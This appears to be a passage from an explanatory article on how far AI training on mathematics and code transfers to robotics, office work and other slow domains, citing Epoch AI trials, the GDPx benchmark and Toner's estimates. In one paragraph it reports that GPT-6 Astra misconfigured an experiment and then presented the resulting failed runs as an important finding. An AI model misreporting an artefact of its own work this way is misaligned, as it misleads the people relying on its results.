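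The most striking claim of transfer concerns robots, where practice is slow. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling them, even in tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It also outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots. However, the lack of explicit training doesn't rule out training on similar tasks, and simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of handling real objects such as cups and cables.

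Epoch AI tested the models on its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the trial covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task.

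The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when asked to design a graphic, but it crammed in so much that the message was hard to see. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A program can check whether such an experiment runs, but recognising that its result is an artefact takes a kind of judgement that tests rarely reward.

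In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported a new trial of those two models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, although the two that did best also had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can evidently improve on benchmarks for months and still fall short of what an employer would accept. However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

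GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers a wider range of professions. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. One finance task involves searching about 2,000 files on a company takeover. *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, from the business site Under30CEO, reports that the best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched in early November, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Newer models have come out since then, and by late November GPT-6.2 Astra was in first place. But Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering, which is one of the easiest fields to grade automatically.

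Neither Epoch's trials nor GDPx can isolate the effect of transfer. Outsiders don't know which kinds of office work the models practised, and a model may fail because a task is long or because it lacks context a colleague would have. Still, the results are evidence against the strongest hope, that training on mathematics and code alone would make a model good at everything else.

Toner's own guess is more moderate. She expects developers to find automatic graders for only a small proportion of the work they care about, but she also expects enough transfer that a model could then learn each further kind of work from hundreds or thousands of carefully chosen examples. That would make training in slow domains much more practical. A laboratory that can run 50 projects at once, each taking 20 days, would have 1,000 scored examples after 400 days. A health service that recorded 1,000 treatment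 decisions in one month and needed a year to see the results would have all the scores 13 months after it started.

Those examples would be more useful if each one applied to a wide range of tasks. Toner leaves open whether a developer could train a model to "manage an online business" or would need separate examples for much smaller jobs, such as booking a flight or scheduling a meeting. A thousand scored cases might be plenty for teaching a model to design experiments in general. But if protein yields, battery materials and crop trials each needed a thousand, the laboratory with room for 50 projects would need more than three years to cover all three, even if crop trials also took only 20 days.
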